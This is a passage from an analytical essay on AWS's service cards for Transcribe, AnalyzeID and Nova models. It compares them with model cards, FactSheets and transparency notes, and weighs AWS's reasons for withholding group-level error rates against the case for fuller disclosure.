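AWS also changed how it reports fairness. Its example now uses a dataset of read speech from 23 groups, defined by ancestry, gender and regional dialect, such as Liberian English and New England English. AWS reports a median word error rate of 2.4%. The rate was 0.9% for native English speakers and 4.8% for non-native speakers. Women had a slightly lower median error rate than men. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference between men and women was less than one error.

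The gap for non-native speakers is the most informative fairness result in either version, because AWS names the group with the higher error rate. The gap is small in absolute terms, at about one error per 100 words for native speakers and five for non-native speakers. But the test used recordings of people reading aloud, from a dataset AWS chose to minimise confounding variation such as noise. Callers to a contact centre speak spontaneously, often over a poor line, and AWS doesn't report the gap for that kind of speech.

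AWS changed both the measure and the kind of speech, so the new figures don't show whether Transcribe has improved since 2023. AWS also left out the minimum for all groups that it gave before. The median is 2.4%, but the worst of the 23 groups could have an error rate well above the non-native average. AWS now summarizes the performance a little more cautiously. It said in 2023 that Transcribe performed "well across demographic attributes", and in 2026 that it performs "reasonably well".

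AWS has expanded the card's scope faster than its supporting evidence. AWS says that accuracy may differ between live and recorded speech and may be noticeably lower in languages with less training data, but it gives no figures for either difference. For most languages other than English, its test data don't include speakers' gender, age or accent.

One assurance in the Transcribe card is too strong. AWS says the service doesn't produce "hallucinated, fabricated, or novel content" because it isn't a generative system, but also warns that music and other sounds can make it insert words that nobody said. Transcribe may still be less prone than a chatbot to inventing whole sentences.

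AWS is more candid about updates. It notifies customers of major changes, such as new features, but not of routine improvements, so the same recording may produce a different transcript from one month to the next, and even a recent card may not describe the model in use. AWS runs automatic checks for falling accuracy and can restore an earlier version.

### The AnalyzeID card in 2026

That problem is greater for AnalyzeID. In July 2026 its card still applied to the November 2022 release and gave the same two F1 scores. AWS says the feature supports documents from the last fifteen years, starting in 2007. That was correct in 2022, but in 2026 the starting year should be 2011. The error has little effect on valid documents, since AWS says licences last at most twelve years and passports ten.

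New licence designs matter more, because AWS estimates that states redesign their licences about every five years. If the redesigns are evenly spread, nearly three-quarters of states would have introduced a new design between November 2022 and July 2026, and the published scores can't cover any of them. Customers can't tell from the card whether AWS has retrained and retested AnalyzeID on the new designs.

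## Why AWS documented services and not models, and what it left out

### Earlier documents for models, services and systems

By the time AWS published its cards, researchers and rival companies had been working on AI documentation for about four years. Krishnaram Kenthapadi, chief scientist at the monitoring company Fiddler AI, told VentureBeat that the cards built on datasheets, model cards, factsheets and system cards. These formats differ mainly in what a single document covers.

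In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed a record of one or two pages for each trained model. It lists the model's intended uses, the uses it doesn't suit, and its results for different groups of people and in different conditions, such as poor light. The card for one of their two examples, a smile detector, shows that when the model labelled a face as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups.

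Mitchell and colleagues' other example is the toxicity model in Perspective API, a cloud service that rates comments. The first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better. They wanted a new card with every release and suggested making cards a standard part of launching such services. So AWS could have used model cards even though it sells its models as services.

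IBM researchers had already proposed documents for whole services. Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018), in *FactSheets*, whose first version appeared before the model card paper, use the example of a service that translates speech. It may need separate models to recognise the words, translate them and speak the result. They give three reasons for documenting the final service:

- Developers who build on a service deal with its interface, not with the models and datasets behind it.
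- The data scientists who make a service usually have expertise that its buyers lack, so buyers need standardised information, as on food labels.
- Safe components can make an unsafe system, and a safe system can contain unsafe components, so someone has to test the whole.

IBM soon widened its focus from services to include models. *Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services* (2019) defines a FactSheet as a collection of information about a model or a service.

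Microsoft's *Transparency Note* (2021) for its speech-to-text feature has the widest scope. Microsoft counts the people who use a system, the people it affects and the place where it runs as parts of the system. The note gives practical advice, such as reading a dictated message back to the user before sending it, and excludes covert surveillance, which the AWS Transcribe card didn't do until 2026. Microsoft explains word error rate but gives no accuracy figures, and says only that it tests each version to avoid large gaps.

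| Document | What one document covers | Results for groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| Model card, as proposed in 2018 | One trained model | Every group tested, with confidence intervals (ranges that show the uncertainty in a result) |
| FactSheet, as proposed in 2018 | One AI service | Every group relevant to customers, with links to the test data |
| Microsoft's speech-to-text note, 2021 | One feature, its users and its setting | None |
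| AWS's cards for the 2022–2024 releases | One feature of a service | Only the lowest score, without the group's name |

### The case for documenting services

In its launch post, AWS says that a card explains a "service or service features" and that the AI is one component of a customer's application, but it doesn't argue for this approach or compare it with documenting models. Charrington (2023) describes the cards as model cards at a "holistic, system level" in *Service Cards and ML Governance with Michael Kearns*, the notes to a podcast interview published a month after the launch.

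Kearns came closer to giving a reason in the interview, where he said that the groups AWS tests for and the datasets it collects differ radically between services. Photographs show skin tone and hair, while recordings reveal accents. He and Roth expand on this in their Amazon Science essay, under the heading "Modality matters". Speech recordings don't normally come with the speaker's race or age, and they doubt that developers should guess race from a voice. AWS therefore collected speech from people with many accents and asked some speakers to report their own demographic details. It avoided relying on professional actors, who are easier to recruit but don't talk like most people.

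This explains why face matching and transcription need different tests, but not why AWS documented services rather than models, because separate model cards could have covered different groups just as easily.

The essay's "last mile" argument is more relevant. In supply chains, the last mile is the final step to the consumer, which the original supplier may have little control over. AWS can't foresee every microphone, camera or hospital ward, so its customers need advice on the whole workflow. But Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to cover recording equipment, surroundings and thresholds too. The last mile is a good reason to include deployment advice, but a model card can include it as well as a service card can.

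The stronger reasons for documenting services are inferences from how they work. Customers receive the output of the whole service, so they need to know how accurate that output is. Suppose AnalyzeID's text-reading model read 98% of fields correctly, and its labelling model then labelled 97% of those correctly. About 95% of the fields would be correct in the final output, a figure that testing either model alone would not produce.

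Documenting services also suits AWS commercially, because it can keep the details of its models private and replace a model, as it did for Transcribe in 2023, without having to document either one. There is no evidence that these advantages influenced the decision.

None of this justifies documenting only the service. Arnold and colleagues suggest that the FactSheet for a composite service could include FactSheets for its components. AWS publishes only a combined score for AnalyzeID. Component results could show whether the mistakes in the state where it scored lowest came from misread print or mislabelled fields.

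AWS left model-level documents to customers who build their own models. According to SiliconANGLE, SageMaker Model Cards automatically record details such as input datasets and training results, and a questionnaire covers performance goals, bias and accuracy. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Cards* presents them as a tool for governance and reporting, so a customer might never publish one. Customers also rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or unknown. AWS's *Model card FAQs* (2026) explains that risk depends on the application, since failing to detect a cyberattack does more damage than misfiling an email. AWS evidently thinks a model's training data and bias results are worth recording, but its public cards contain little of this information about its own models.

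### How well the label fits

"Service card" was too broad a name for the first three documents, each of which covered one feature. The narrow scope was useful because each test result applied to a clearly defined task. The 2026 rewrite of the Transcribe card comes much closer to documenting a whole service, since it covers language identification, redaction of personal information and toxicity detection.

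The "service" label became harder to justify when AWS extended the series to foundation models, large models that customers can use for many tasks. In December 2024, AWS announced cards for several members of its Nova and Titan families, including a single card for Nova Micro, Lite and Pro. AWS's *Resources that promote AI transparency* now describes the cards as covering "our AI services and models". But the cards' standard opening paragraph, which appears in AWS's *Amazon Nova Act*, still defines a card as a document about a service.

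*Amazon Nova 2 Lite* (2025) calls the product both a foundation model and a "managed sub-service" of Amazon Bedrock, AWS's platform for using such models. The distinction is real, because the card applies to Nova 2 Lite on Bedrock, and AWS warns that some of it doesn't apply to versions that customers have adapted in SageMaker or to Nova models on Amazon's public website.

On Bedrock, the software filters the customer's request, may add material such as web search results, generates an answer and then filters the answer. The same trained model could behave differently on another service with other filters or search tools. AWS obscures this by writing that "the model" does the filtering.

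Amazon also publishes model cards for Nova. Amazon (2025) subtitled *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* "Technical Report and Model Card" and used the same words for its report on the Nova 2 family. The Bedrock documentation contains another kind of model card. AWS's *Nova Lite* card lists the amount of text the model accepts, the regions where it is available and sample code, but no test results. For performance, both this card and AWS's *Nova 2 Lite* card refer readers to a "model/service card".

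AWS uses the term "model card" for technical reports, specification sheets and customers' records of their own models. A specification sheet without test results falls well short of what Mitchell and colleagues proposed. Still, Amazon now documents both the model and the service when the model is the product. It doesn't appear to have published model cards for the models inside Rekognition, Textract or Transcribe.

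With foundation models, the customer's particular task matters more than either label. Kearns and Hallinan emphasised narrow definitions of the use case at re:Invent in 2023, according to AWS's summary of their session. The Nova 2 Lite card works through one such case, in which a shop turns a list of features into a catalogue entry for bin bags. AWS counts the result as effective if a skilled evaluator finds that it:

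- doesn't contradict the facts supplied
- contains nothing toxic or unsafe
- includes all the key product information
- is coherent and organised.

AWS then tells customers to write their own definition and have several people judge each test. This is sensible for such a general model, but it leaves most of the measurement to the customer. AWS says it tested Nova 2 Lite with proprietary datasets, human evaluators and two outside benchmarks, but gives no scores.

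### What AWS left out, and Kearns's defence

The most important omissions from the first cards are the names of the worst-performing groups and a proper description of the test data. AWS also says little about its training data. Mitchell and colleagues accept that companies may need to keep training data private, but ask them to disclose at least how it is distributed across groups.

Kearns said in the interview that AWS staff had debated how much to publish. They decided not to name the groups for now, partly because the group the service does worst on, and how badly it does, can change radically between datasets. He gave speech recognition as an example.

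This is a fair concern when scores are close. In iBeta's test of Rekognition, one or two failed matches might have decided which group came last, so naming that group could have misled customers. But a dataset that can't reliably identify the worst-performing group can't reliably measure the lowest score either, and AWS did publish that score.

Variation between datasets is a reason to publish several results rather than none. If a service worked equally well for six groups, and chance alone decided which one came last in a test, the same group would come last in three independent tests only once in 36 times. Customers who saw that happen would have good reason to suspect a real disadvantage. If a different group came last each time, the results would support Kearns.

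Mitchell and colleagues recommend reporting results on several datasets. AWS already tests on several, so it could follow this recommendation without running new tests. Confidence intervals would show readers which differences were too small to matter.

Some gaps are also more stable than Kearns's argument suggests, such as those the Federation of American Scientists found in face recognition for women and Black people. The gap for non-native speakers in the 2026 Transcribe card may be stable too, but it comes from a single dataset.

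Kearns's other reason for not naming groups was that AWS doesn't aim for equal error rates. Much academic work on fairness does, for example by requiring a lender's software to reject creditworthy applicants from every group at the same rate. Kearns objected that if one group is harder to serve, the only way to equalize error rates may be to deliberately do worse on the others. Facial hair, for instance, hides part of the face, so face matching may make more errors in a group where beards are common. AWS instead tries to make each group's error rate as low as possible, usually by collecting more and better data for the group with the highest rate.

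Kearns is right about this goal. Suppose a service has an error rate of 2% for one group and 6% for another. Raising the lower rate to 6% would make the rates equal but help nobody. Cutting the rates to 1% and 4% would help both groups, even though the ratio between the rates would rise from three to four.

But the goal doesn't justify withholding the results, because nobody can check that every group's error rate is falling without seeing each rate. AWS customers could use the rates too. A bank that knew its face matching made more errors on people with beards could offer them another way to prove who they are. Kearns and Roth also describe a more equal goal in their essay, which is for transcription to be "roughly equally performant across accents".

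Kearns said that many datasets go into training and testing, and that AWS designs some tests to be unusually hard, which makes the results look worse. Building a model also involves much trial and error over its design. He said there was a fear that facts about the data would mislead people who didn't know the rest of the process.

Omitting details makes some sense for training data, since a list of sources doesn't show how a model will behave, but much less for test data. To judge the 92% in Transcribe's 2023 card, a reader needs to know how many people spoke and what equipment recorded them, not how AWS designed the model. AWS could publish these details without releasing anyone's voice or photograph. Results from hard tests may be the most useful to a customer with poor cameras, but for face matching AWS gives results only for good photographs.

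Amazon has been more open about training data when outsiders have asked specific questions. AWS's Nova 2 Lite card lists broad types of data: licensed, proprietary, open source and publicly available. The *Amazon Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, also records that Amazon licenses, crawls and synthetically generates data for its Nova models, and has people create or annotate it.

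AWS may also have wanted to avoid bad publicity after the disputes over Rekognition, but this is speculation. Kearns didn't give it as a reason.

### Whether disclosure should depend on goodwill

Jessica Newman, who directed the AI Security Initiative at the University of California, Berkeley, told Dastin and Dave that "we shouldn't be dependent upon the goodwill of companies" for basic details of such influential systems, and she called for more industry standards. AWS's cards illustrate her concern, because AWS chooses the groups, the dataset and the measure, and can change them at will. When it rewrote the Transcribe card in 2026, it dropped the minimum score for all groups.

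Researchers had recognised the problem when they proposed these documents. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card is only as reliable as the people who create it. They doubted that standards could prevent misleading cards in the near future, and also recommended outside audits. Arnold and colleagues didn't want suppliers to choose their own measures and test conditions, because they could pick those that made their services look good. But they thought FactSheets should be voluntary at first, while suppliers and customers worked out what to include. They expected competition and peer pressure to encourage adoption.

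The FactSheets paper proposed that a supplier could add results to a FactSheet but never remove any, and that each change to the service would require a new version. AWS's cards would have been much more useful if AWS had followed this rule and kept the old versions public, because customers could still see the launch figures for Rekognition and Transcribe and compare them with later ones.

A standard would also have to settle how long the documents should be. Someone who had worked on similar labels at two large companies told Dastin and Dave that it was hard to make the labels short enough to read, yet detailed and current enough to reflect frequent software changes.

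Voluntary documents vary in quality. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) found intended uses in almost all the model cards it examined, but fewer covered limitations or inappropriate uses. None discussed trade-offs, such as accuracy against fairness, or explained how the model reached its results. AWS's cards do better on limitations and trade-offs, for example by discussing identical twins and make-up. Amazon also links to the card for Nova Micro, Lite and Pro in its voluntary transparency report to the OECD.

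Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models to publish a summary of the training content. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin evaluates these summaries. AIAL's undated *Amazon Nova 2* reports that the lab couldn't find a summary for the model, which Amazon released in December 2025. One was available by August 2026. AIAL's *Nova 2 Lite* (2026) gives it about 88% for transparency and 84% for usefulness in the category that assesses the document itself, but only 60% for correctness.

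The requirement doesn't fill the gaps in the first three cards. It applies to general-purpose models, not to a specialised face matcher or document reader, and a summary of training content doesn't show how accurate a service is for each group.
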